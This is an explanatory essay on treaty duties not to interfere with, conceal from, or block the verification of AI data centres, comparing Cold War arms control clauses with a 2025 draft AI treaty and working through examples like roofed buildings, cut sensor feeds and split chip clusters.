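# Treaty duties not to impede the verification and outside observation of AI data centres

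## What would a duty not to impede verification of AI computing require?

A duty not to impede verification is a promise between states not to interfere with each other's checks. It comes from arms control, where verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. A state that can hide or fake the evidence its rival relies on can make almost any limit worthless. Researchers now propose similar promises for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), which would mostly limit large-scale computing. This computing takes place inside buildings that the owner can screen from view, wire and lock largely as it likes.

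Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to declare in advance every training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above a set size. A observes B's large data centre through satellite photographs and a sensor that sends it a record of traffic on the data cables, and it would also like to send an inspector. B then roofs over one of the buildings, which hides the cooling units and the loading dock from the satellites. A month later it cuts the sensor feed, and when A's inspector arrives, the guards turn her away. However, nobody can show that B carried out a training run it failed to declare.

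Whether B has broken its word depends on which promises it made. Cutting the feed breaches a *non-interference duty*, a promise not to attack, blind, jam or otherwise disrupt another party's means of verification. The new roof touches none of A's equipment, so it falls under a *non-concealment duty*, a promise not to deliberately hide things in ways that impede verification. B may say that it only wanted to keep the snow off, so the word "deliberately" matters. Turning the inspector away breaches an *access duty*, a promise to let inspectors or instruments in and to help them. If B never made that promise, its guards did nothing wrong. Reading "disrupt" to cover shutting the gate would make every fence a violation, and no state would knowingly agree to that.

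B can comply with the non-interference and non-concealment duties by doing nothing, because both only forbid acts. The access duty requires B to help by issuing visas, providing an escort, opening doors, supplying electricity for the instrument and having someone answer questions. If the sensor had broken down on its own, a non-interference duty would not have required B to do anything, and A would still have no readings. Only an access duty would have obliged B to let a technician in to repair it.

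The non-interference duty therefore protects rather little inside a building until an access duty has allowed an instrument to be installed there. The access duty also exposes a state to more risk, because visitors may learn things unrelated to the agreement. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) sort ten methods partly by whether they require the suspected state's permission or can work with little or no cooperation from it. They expect on-site inspections in particular to raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty.

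Most people who have worked on the problem do not think the least demanding promises would be enough. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, seven include on-site inspectors, while only four include checking mechanisms built into the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet and that physical access can often substitute for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A sensor like the one in the example is therefore needed between visits, and B did more damage by stopping both the inspections and the sensor than it would have done by stopping only one.

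### What there is to check

An AI compute facility is a data centre, or part of one, with enough AI chips to train or run large AI models. AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The usual standard of comparison is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. The chips sit in servers, often eight to a server, and fast cables connect the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one job. The facility also has power supplies and extensive cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity becomes heat. Data enters and leaves through an external connection called an uplink.

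The uplink is a natural place for a sensor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one that would capture all traffic in and out, timestamp it and keep a hash, a short code that changes if the data change. The operator could later have to show that its declared jobs match the recorded traffic. If the feed is cut, the record has a gap, and B's declarations about the missing hours can't be checked against it.

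A job on AI chips, or workload, is usually either *training* or *inference*. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that make it up, until the model performs well. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer users' questions, without changing its parameters. The same chips can do both, so A could count every chip in B's building correctly and still not know whether they were running a model for customers or training a new one.

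This is why proposals start from hardware. Chips are expensive and come from a narrow supply chain, so Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking them from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Large data centres are also conspicuous because of their size and power supplies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues judge that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. These are untested judgements by people who want such a treaty, though it is hard to dispute that larger sites are easier to find.

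Software is much harder to observe than hardware. Anyone can copy it in moments, satellites cannot photograph it, and outsiders generally need the owner's permission to read it and learn what it does. Scher and Thiergart count classifying workloads among the core difficulties when the operator is trying to deceive, even for observers with a good view of the machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that inspectors may well review the code that runs on monitored chips, but that this cannot rule out progress on algorithms in a small, undetected data centre.

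Better algorithms also make monitoring hardware less effective. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. At roughly that size, Scher and colleagues are no longer confident that anyone could find the site.

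### From chips and days to FLOP

The "set size" in A and B's agreement needs a unit. A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures computing speed. An *H100-equivalent* is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, whatever chips supply it. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which uses 16 binary digits for each number.

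They also reckon that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. That gives the useful speed of one chip:

- 7.3 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 631,000 seconds
- 10²² FLOP ÷ 631,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for 16 chips
- 1.6 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 16 ≈ 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for one chip

Scher and colleagues assume that the job uses 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast as in 16-bit, and that it reaches only half of the chip's 8-bit speed. These two factors cancel, so the answer is almost exactly the chip's rated 16-bit speed, even though no real job keeps a chip fully busy. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic, so a less skilled operator might need twice as long.

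One H100-equivalent thus does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP a day, and for any facility

total FLOP ≈ number of H100-equivalents × days × 8.6 × 10¹⁹.

The table applies this to two sizes of run. The MIRI draft requires a state to report any run above 10²² FLOP beforehand and bans new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 7 days | about 2 years |
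| 1,000 | about 3 hours | about 12 days |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | about 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours |

For comparison, Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or less than five days' work for 10,000 chips. The shortest times in the table are optimistic, because it is difficult to start a job on 100,000 chips and keep them all busy, but an error of a factor of two or three would not change the conclusion for A and B. Suppose their agreement covers runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and B's data centre holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. If a sensor feed is interrupted for three days, B has time for two undeclared runs. At a site of 1,000 chips the same outage would matter far less, because B would need almost two weeks for one run. Any allowance for short interruptions would therefore have to depend on the size of the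 facility, since even 72 hours could be long enough to defeat the agreement at the largest sites.

The roof affects verification more slowly. It keeps A from noticing new cooling units or deliveries of equipment, so A can no longer tell whether B still has 10,000 chips or now has 30,000. It does not hide runs themselves, because satellites could not see them even without the roof.

### Who is watching

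So far the observer has been a rival state, which is the case the older promises were written for. In past arms control treaties, a state's own tools for observing others from a distance, such as satellites and signals interception, are called *national technical means* (NTM). A can use them without B's consent, so it mainly wants B not to interfere. Wasil and colleagues stretch the term to cover whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence, which B can obstruct in different ways, for example by stopping its engineers from talking to foreigners. A treaty that protects "national technical means" would need to define which of these it includes. Wasil and colleagues also think that a non-interference commitment like the one in START, the US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms, could make satellite observation more effective, even though A can photograph B without any agreement.

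An international inspectorate works for all the parties. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the IAEA as combining accounts of nuclear material with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery. Restraint alone would leave such a body with little but the satellite imagery, so it also needs the access duty. Its reports may carry more weight with third countries than A's accusations against B would.

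Unlike any foreigner, B's own regulator can require companies to report their chips, go through sales records and send in the police. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers ways for the United States to check that exported chips are where the buyer says they are, including video inspections of data centres and a test that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers trusted servers. Regulators may get practice with these methods, which could later serve an international agreement. But a company that obstructs B's regulator breaks domestic law, not a promise to A. And A has little reason to rely on the regulator's word if B's government is behind the hidden project. In the scheme proposed by Scher and colleagues, each state first gathers its own chips into declared sites, and they concede that a country could purposely undermine its own effort.

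Finally, private researchers and journalists buy commercial satellite pictures, read company filings and talk to people. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial imagery to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Some duties would help such people incidentally. For example, a duty on B not to hide a building from A's satellites would also keep it visible to commercial ones. But B could still expel a reporter who was asking about the building's electricity supply, and a promise covering only the parties' own means of verification would not prohibit this. If A expects to rely on published work, it has to ask separately for protection for the people who produce it.

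No treaty known to be in force in late November 2026 imposes any of the three duties on AI computing. The United States and China have come closest to discussing the subject, though not very close. In September they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the incident channel was still not operating in mid-November. President Trump then announced "joint guardrails" with China, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the US, the UK and the EU have signed, deals with human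 rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, it does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and a government would be likely to classify a data centre it wanted to hide as one of those activities.

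## How did arms control treaties ban interference and concealment?

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that contained a non-interference duty and a non-concealment duty, but no access duty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. The SALT I Interim Agreement, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, put a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for such missiles. Neither side could send inspectors to the other, so each had to judge the other's compliance using its own satellites, radars and listening stations.

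Article XII of the ABM Treaty, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, protected national technical means (NTM) of verification in three short paragraphs. The first required each party to use its NTM "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". The second required each party "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party", and the third banned "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". Article V of the Interim Agreement, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), had the same wording. It ended by stating that neither side had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

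The words "shall use" literally oblige each side to watch the other, but in practice they worked as consent to being watched, because a government that had agreed to them could hardly keep calling the other's satellite surveillance hostile. The reference to international law limits that consent. Satellites may pass over any country, since no state owns outer space, but aircraft need permission to enter national airspace. The Soviet Union, which had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory in 1960, could have done so again in 1973 without breaching either agreement, because the second paragraph protects only NTM that operate in accordance with the first.

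The two 1972 agreements did not define interference. The State Department's later analysis of the New START treaty, hosted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, gives destroying, blinding and jamming as examples. The promise not to interfere covers such acts, but not the ability to commit them. The United States and the Soviet Union later tested anti-satellite weapons against their own targets without breaking either agreement.

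Concealment was a violation only if it was deliberate and also impeded verification. Hiding a new missile submarine under camouflage netting would be a violation, because it would deliberately impede verification of the Interim Agreement's limits on submarine launchers. The same netting over a tank depot would not be, since neither agreement limited tanks. Smoke from a factory fire that covered the shipyard for a week would impede verification, but it would not be a violation because it was unintended. A yard that had always built its submarines in a covered hall could continue to do so under the sentence about current practices.

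### From "deliberate" to a list of exceptions

SALT II, signed in June 1979, repeats the three paragraphs as Article XV. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty (1979) includes the two governments' agreed clarifications. One defines deliberate concealment as measures carried out deliberately to hinder or impede verification. The purpose must therefore be to hinder verification, so deliberately putting up a building for another reason is not covered. Another clarification extends the ban to missile tests, including attempts to hide which missile belongs to which launcher. A third allows tests of penetration aids, the decoys and similar devices that help warheads get past missile defences, even though their purpose is to deceive sensors.

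Article XVII of SALT II also refers questions of "unintended interference" to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint US–Soviet body where either side could raise a problem without accusing the other of cheating.

Later treaties dropped the word "deliberate" from their bans on concealment. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required both sides to eliminate their intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles, and its Article XII bans concealment measures that impede verification, whatever the motive (Reagan Library, 1987). START I (1991), the first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear arms, also banned concealment that impedes verification by national technical means, according to a State Department summary from that year quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*. Article X of New START (2010) keeps this form (NTI, *Treaty Between the United States of America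 and the Russian Federation*).

Under the wording used from 1987, an accuser no longer had to prove why the other side had concealed something, but the drafters listed what remained allowed. New START, for example, exempts the usual cover at missile bases and shelters against the weather. This is a good trade for the accuser, because it is far easier to check whether a roof is of a permitted kind than to find out why it was built. In the earlier example, B's claim that it only wanted to keep the snow off would be a good defence under the 1972 wording, but under the later wording it would help only if an exemption covered that kind of roof.

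All six agreements contain the non-interference promise in nearly the same words.

| Agreement | Banned concealment | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Deliberate measures that impede verification | Ended in June 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Deliberate measures that impede verification | Expired in October 1977 |
| SALT II (1979) | Deliberate measures that impede verification, with definitions | Never entered into force |
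| INF Treaty (1987) | Any measures that impede verification, with exemptions | Ended in August 2019 |
| START I (1991) | Any measures that impede verification, with exemptions | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START (2010) | Any measures that impede verification, with exemptions | Expired in February 2026 |

### Why the superpowers accepted being watched

In the early 1960s Soviet diplomats argued at the United Nations that gathering intelligence from orbit was illegal. They dropped the argument in 1963, by which time the Soviet Union had reconnaissance satellites of its own. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on satellites to know what weapons the other had, and neither could have stopped the other's satellites without an attack that might have started a war. The obvious alternative to satellites was inspectors, whom the Soviet Union had long resisted.

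Each government therefore gave up little by making these promises. It agreed not to hide things from cameras it could not get rid of anyway, and in return it could expect to keep a clear view of the other side. The United States probably gained more, since Soviet analysts could learn a good deal about American forces from newspapers and budget hearings. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting national technical means (NTM) and banning interference with them.

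Negotiators also made verification easier by limiting things a satellite could count. The Interim Agreement froze silos and submarine launch tubes but left out warheads, which nobody could see from above. Where photographs left doubt, SALT II used counting rules. If either side had ever tested a type of launcher with a missile carrying several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted as having such a missile. The treaty also counted all the silos in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as having these missiles.

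SALT II required the Soviet Union to make some of its equipment recognisable. The country had 31 tanker aircraft of a type also used as a heavy bomber, and within six months of the treaty's entry into force it had to give them visible features showing that they could not do a bomber's job. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty* describes a similar rule in START I, under which training launchers must differ from real mobile launchers in ways that NTM can observe. These rules go beyond a ban on hiding because they require a party to help the observer, although nobody needs to enter a base.

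An AI agreement could copy this only in part, because counting chips does not show what they are used for. The nearest equivalent to the counting rule would treat every chip in a large facility as if it were being used for training. That would be simple to check, but it would also cover every company that only runs finished models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* says the United States and Russia still get most of their compliance information from NTM, but that treaties since the 1980s have added data exchanges and on-site inspections to confirm it. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. These new access rights supplemented the earlier promises not to interfere or conceal.

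### What the clauses left open about espionage

None of the articles defines NTM. In 1972 the United States still kept its photographic satellites officially secret, and President Carter first acknowledged them publicly in 1978. The vague term let both governments sign without admitting what systems they had. The State Department's analysis of New START is only slightly more specific, describing NTM as systems "such as reconnaissance satellites" that collect information useful for verification.

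The articles left at least two matters unsettled. One is which uses of a satellite they protect. They cover national technical means (NTM) used to provide assurance of compliance, but a satellite that photographs silos also photographs airfields and factories, and no one can separate the pictures taken to verify a treaty from those taken to plan a war. In practice the protection has to cover the whole satellite, because nobody can jam it for only some of its pictures.

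The other issue was human spies, hidden microphones and tapped cables. A person who steals documents about missile numbers gathers evidence on compliance but breaks the law of the country where the theft happens. Lawyers still disagree about whether international law forbids peacetime espionage. The treaties did not settle this, and neither government took them to mean that it had to let spies go. Anyone who wants an AI agreement to protect whistleblowers, whom Wasil and colleagues count among NTM, therefore cannot assume that the treaties' phrase "national technical means" covers them.

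### The dispute over missile telemetry

The concealment ban was hardest to apply to radio signals. During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements of its own performance, such as acceleration and fuel flow, to the engineers who built it. The other side can intercept these measurements, called telemetry, and learn about properties of the missile that photographs do not show.

SALT II depended on such properties. It distinguished light from heavy intercontinental missiles partly by throw-weight, the combined weight of the warheads, their release mechanism and the penetration aids. Each side could introduce only one new type of light missile. A missile generally counted as new if its throw-weight, or one of several other measurements, differed by more than 5% from an existing missile's.

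A simplified calculation shows why telemetry mattered. Suppose analysts estimate from fuel flow that a missile's last stage pushes with a force of 200,000 newtons. Just before the engine stops, the telemetry shows the missile accelerating at 50 metres per second squared.

- Total mass = 200,000 ÷ 50 = 4,000 kg
- Throw-weight = 4,000 kg − 1,000 kg for the empty stage = 3,000 kg

If the throw-weight were 5% higher, at 3,150 kg, the acceleration would be about 48.2 instead of 50. An analyst with the acceleration readings can notice that difference. If the readings are encrypted, the analyst has to rely on radar tracking and photographs, which are much less exact.

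In 1978, during the negotiations, the Soviet Union encrypted some of the telemetry from its missile tests. This caused alarm in Washington, where the Senate would have to approve any treaty and wanted to know whether it could be verified. Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator, had sent the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1978) a paper on that question in February.

The two sides compromised in a "common understanding" under Article XV. Each party may transmit telemetry however it likes, "including its encryption", but neither may deliberately deny telemetry to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The compromise allowed encryption because telemetry also contains information about things SALT II did not limit, such as a missile's guidance, which both sides wanted to keep secret.

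SALT II did not stop the Soviet Union from encrypting missile test data, and the encryption became more extensive. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that this violated the treaty, which both governments had promised to respect although it was not in force. The administration also suspected that a missile the Soviet government described as a modernised older one was a second new type, which the treaty banned. Throw-weight was one of the measurements in dispute. The Soviet government replied that it was withholding nothing needed for verification and invited the Americans to name the data they were missing. They refused because the answer would have shown what their listening stations could and could not pick up.

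Neither position was absurd, because whether encryption impeded verification depended on what the hidden channels contained and what the United States had learned by other means. Each side knew only its own part of this. To prove its case, the United States would have had to show which measurements it lacked, and a Soviet engineer could have used that list to decide what to encrypt next. The Soviet Union could not have proved its innocence without decrypting the signals it claimed a right to keep secret. The two sides could argue the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, but the Commission had no way to supply the missing facts.

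START I removed the condition. The State Department's 1991 summary describes a ban on any practice that denies full access to telemetry, including encryption and jamming. The country conducting a test also had to hand over recordings. According to an analysis of the telemetry protocol, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, the tapes had to contain all the telemetry broadcast during the flight. The protocol, as later amended and reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, set a deadline of 65 days after the test. As an exception, countries had a limited right to encapsulate data, which means storing them on board for later recovery instead of broadcasting them.

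The new rule was easier to enforce because a listener can tell when a signal is encrypted, and nobody has to show that the missing data mattered. The tapes also made the quality of each side's listening stations less important, so neither side had to reveal its stations' weaknesses.

Better drafting does not fully explain the improvement, though. START I came when the Soviet Union was opening up in many other ways, and a government that wanted to obstruct could still have sent bad tapes or exploited the exception. The rule also exposed secrets, because each side handed over more data about its missiles' performance than it needed to prove compliance.

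New START required much less. Under Article IX, the two countries exchange telemetry only by mutual agreement and on an equal number of launches, up to a maximum of five a year according to the State Department's analysis. For each launch a party chooses, the telemetry annex, published by the Department of Defense, requires it to announce every frequency to the nearest tenth of a megahertz and explain how the signal is modulated. The treaty could require less data because it did not limit throw-weight, so neither side needed telemetry to check the main limits.

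Drafters of an AI agreement should avoid bans that apply only when an act "impedes verification", at least where the observer would have to reveal its methods to prove a breach. Suppose A monitors B through a sensor on B's data cables, and B may filter or encrypt the sensor's feed unless this impedes verification. If A complains, B can ask which records A is missing, and the answer would show B how A looks for hidden training runs. A clause requiring a continuous feed in an agreed format would avoid this problem, because both sides can see a gap or an unreadable record. START I's parties accepted a general ban on encryption for missile tests, but B could not accept one for a data centre, where ordinary traffic is full of customers' encrypted data. The clause would therefore have to define the format narrowly.

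Even in New START, the general ban on concealment covers only measures that "impede" verification, so the same problem remains in a milder form. It matters less for a large object that everybody knows satellites can photograph. If B puts a tarpaulin over a missile, A reveals no secret by complaining.

### Were these promises only ever bilateral?

All the clauses described so far bound two rivals with similar abilities. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined whether this was typical, using a database at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It contains 10 clauses against interfering with NTM and 7 bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty protecting NTM would be something new.

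The texts of two multilateral treaties contradict the description "all bilateral". The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. Its Article XV forbids interference with "national or multinational technical means" and concealment that impedes verification, but exempts concealment that is part of normal training, maintenance and operations. Article IV of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) also forbids interference. It has no matching ban on concealment, and it preserves each state's right to protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. The discrepancy may arise because the database classifies these clauses under another heading.

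A weaker version of the finding still holds. The CFE Treaty had many parties, but in 1990 they belonged to two opposing military alliances, so it resembled a bilateral bargain. The CTBT is properly multilateral but has never entered into force. There is therefore little experience of how such a clause would work among a large number of states. Most of these states have no reconnaissance satellites, so they would be promising not to disturb other countries' satellites without gaining protection for any of their own.

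The CTBT clause may still be the more useful model for AI, because it bars states from interfering with NTM and also with "elements of the verification regime", which include the treaty's own network of monitoring stations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 337 facilities in that network. They also find that inspectors employed by an international body use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom the parties send to each other. If an international inspectorate installed sensors in data centres, the CTBT wording would protect them, but a promise that covered only NTM would not.

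Andersson Sundén and colleagues also describe the non-interference clauses as having legalised surveillance by NTM. That is fair for the two parties' satellite surveillance of each other, but it is too broad if NTM includes every kind of intelligence gathering, since the clauses only protect methods that were already lawful.

### What remains in force

New START was the last of the US–Russian treaties in the table. Its ten-year term could be extended once, by up to five years, and President Biden used that extension in 2021, so the treaty could not continue beyond February 2026. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Russia ended on-site inspections and the required data exchanges in 2023, although both governments claimed to be keeping to the numerical limits. Verification in the treaty's last three years therefore depended almost entirely on satellites and other NTM,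 and the treaty's expiry ended the promise not to interfere with them.

Russia and the United States both treat New START as finished. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* (2026), Russia's foreign ministry declared the parties "no longer bound by any obligations" under the treaty, including its core provisions. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the treaty and its central limits had expired. Neither statement singled out the NTM clause, and neither government is known to have promised to keep observing it. The CFE Treaty is no substitute, because Russia left it in November 2023 and the NATO members then suspended it.

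The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits American and Russian underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, contains the same non-interference sentence and still seems to be in force. It renews automatically every five years unless one side gives notice, and neither is known to have done so. Its text protects only NTM used to verify that treaty, which are mainly seismic stations. But a satellite that watches a nuclear test site also passes over missile fields, so the protection may be somewhat wider in practice. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which also binds China, requires a state to consult others before activities in space that might harmfully interfere with theirs, a much weaker duty than not interfering.

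China has never been a party to any of the US–Soviet or US–Russian agreements. It signed the CTBT, which includes a non-interference clause, in September 1996 but has not ratified it. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Blinding the CTBT's monitoring stations might well count as such an act, but it is more doubtful that jamming a rival's satellite once would. No agreement in force is known to bar China from interfering with another country's NTM. China has nevertheless accepted a more intrusive duty under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires it to admit international inspectors. Its lack of NTM commitments may therefore have more to do with its absence from nuclear arms control than with any objection to verification itself.

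That absence continues for now. When New START expired, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at the current stage", because its arsenal was much smaller than those of Russia and the United States. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the three countries met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the dialogue had no timetable and that President Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits on arsenals in the joint statement, but noted that President Xi had left out China's usual condition that the other two countries make deep cuts before it will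 negotiate.

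## What do the draft AI agreements say about interference and concealment?

MIRI's draft, from November 2025, is the fullest of the draft agreements, and it takes its clauses on interference and concealment almost word for word from the 1972 US-Soviet arms control agreements. Scher and colleagues wrote it to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers of chips and coordinate the monitoring. Other states could join but would not have a seat on the council at first.

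Article X reuses the ABM Treaty's three paragraphs on national technical means (NTM). The main change is from "the other Party" to "other Parties", which extends a promise between two rivals to many states. A new sentence encourages, but does not oblige, parties to support each other's observation of countries outside the agreement. Article I is a little stricter and requires parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in those countries.

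### What the drafters left out

Scher and colleagues dropped the 1972 sentence about current construction and overhaul practices without adding another maintenance exemption. Only the word "deliberate" distinguishes ordinary building work from a violation, and the draft does not define it.

Whether B's roof breaks the agreement depends on what "deliberate" means. If it means only that B intended to build the roof, then B breaks the agreement whenever it covers something A needs to see, whatever its reasons. If the word has the meaning that SALT II gave it, A has to prove a motive. Either way, the draft has none of the listed exceptions found in the treaties from 1987 onwards. An honest operator therefore cannot point to a rule that permits its roof, and a dishonest one can still claim that it built the roof to keep off snow.

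Restoring the 1972 clause that protected "current" practices would not help much. Shipyards and missile plants then had settled ways of working, and each side had photographed the other's for years. Data centre operators keep changing their buildings and cooling systems, so the same clause would soon be out of date. An AI agreement needs a list of permitted practices that someone can update. Under the draft, the Technical Body could do this by proposing new technical definitions for Article X, which stand unless the United States or China vetoes them.

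The non-interference clause also does not cover the agreement's own monitoring equipment, such as the cameras and sensors that the Technical Body could install inside data centres under Article VII. Scher and colleagues cite the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as a precedent but did not adopt its protection for monitoring stations. The gap is probably small, because Article VII obliges parties to accept continuous on-site verification, and unplugging a camera would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

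The draft protects whistleblowers better than any of the older treaties do. A separate paragraph of Article X forbids retaliation against people who in good faith report concealed chips, undeclared data centres or attempts to evade verification, and against their families. It also cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent such reports and requires parties to offer whistleblowers asylum. If B punished an engineer for talking to A, B would violate the agreement. Scher and colleagues added these protections because nothing in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects informants from their own governments. They did not include payments to informants, since a government might see those as bribing its citizens to defect.

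### Would a party have to tolerate hacking?

Article II of the MIRI draft defines NTM as satellite, aerial, cyber, signals and imagery capabilities "and other remote-sensing capabilities", provided that parties use them for verification consistent with the agreement. A companion version, published online for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same list in its Article II and the same two duties in its Article X.

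Signals interception was already part of arms control, as the dispute over Soviet telemetry showed, but "cyber" is new. Suppose A's intelligence service breaks into the network of B's data centre and installs a program that counts the chips in use. On a literal reading, the program is a cyber capability that A employs for verification, so deleting it would be interference, and B's security staff would have to leave it in place if they found it.

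The drafters' notes do not address this, and the text can be read either way. Article X protects only NTM that operate in accordance with international law, but lawyers disagree about whether espionage is lawful, so this condition does little to resolve the question. The phrase "other remote-sensing capabilities" is better evidence, because it suggests that everything earlier in the list also works from a distance. "Cyber" would then cover timing a server's replies or mapping public internet connections, but not breaking in. The traditional examples of interference (destroying, blinding and jamming) also partly favour B, since changing a password is none of these, although deleting A's program is closer to them.

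B has a strong reason to reject the literal reading. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort against a state that appears to be building superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if the action is measured. A program that counts B's chips might also be able to disable them or copy the models they run. B could not be sure which of these A intended, and no government is likely to let a rival keep that kind of access.

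The concealment duty raises a related problem. If signals interception counts as NTM, encrypting a data centre's traffic conceals its contents from NTM. B can answer that it encrypts to protect its customers, but because "deliberate" is undefined and encryption is not exempt, B depends on A to accept that answer. The simplest remedy would be to remove "cyber" from the definition and add a sentence allowing every party to secure its networks in the usual ways. A would lose little, because agencies that break into networks do not rely on the target's consent.

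### Splitting up chips, and research that would make it worthwhile

Article X covers observation from a distance, and Article V is meant to ensure that the parties make truthful declarations. Article V requires each party to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. Paragraph 3 forbids parties to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to avoid this requirement. Chips count as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if a network lets them work on jobs together.

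Suppose a company in B has 160 H100s in one hall. By the formula given earlier, these chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for new training runs, in about 73 days. The company then moves the chips to ten towns, with 16 in each and no connection between the groups. None of the groups is now large enough to require declaration, and each would need two years to reach the limit. Paragraph 3 prohibits the move if the company made it to escape declaration. A company that had always kept 16 chips at each of ten branches would be doing nothing wrong.

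The answer again depends on motive, which is easier to judge here than with the roof because sales and shipping records can show where the chips used to be. Regardless of motive, Paragraph 2 also prohibits linking small groups of chips into a larger cluster or using them for prohibited training.

Splitting would be far more attractive if the ten groups could train one model together over ordinary internet connections. Article VIII therefore restricts research on "distributed or decentralized training methods" that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips, partly because a data centre that needs less electricity is easier to hide. The Technical Body would decide which research to prohibit and which only to monitor. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

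Article VIII restricts research on means of evasion even if the researcher has no wish to evade anything. It could apply to a scientist who wants universities to be able to pool their computers. Arms control never went this far, since it left both superpowers free to develop anti-satellite weapons and decoys. Scher and colleagues cite no treaty as a precedent for the article. Their precedents are mostly American secrecy and export laws, along with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary limits on genetic engineering.

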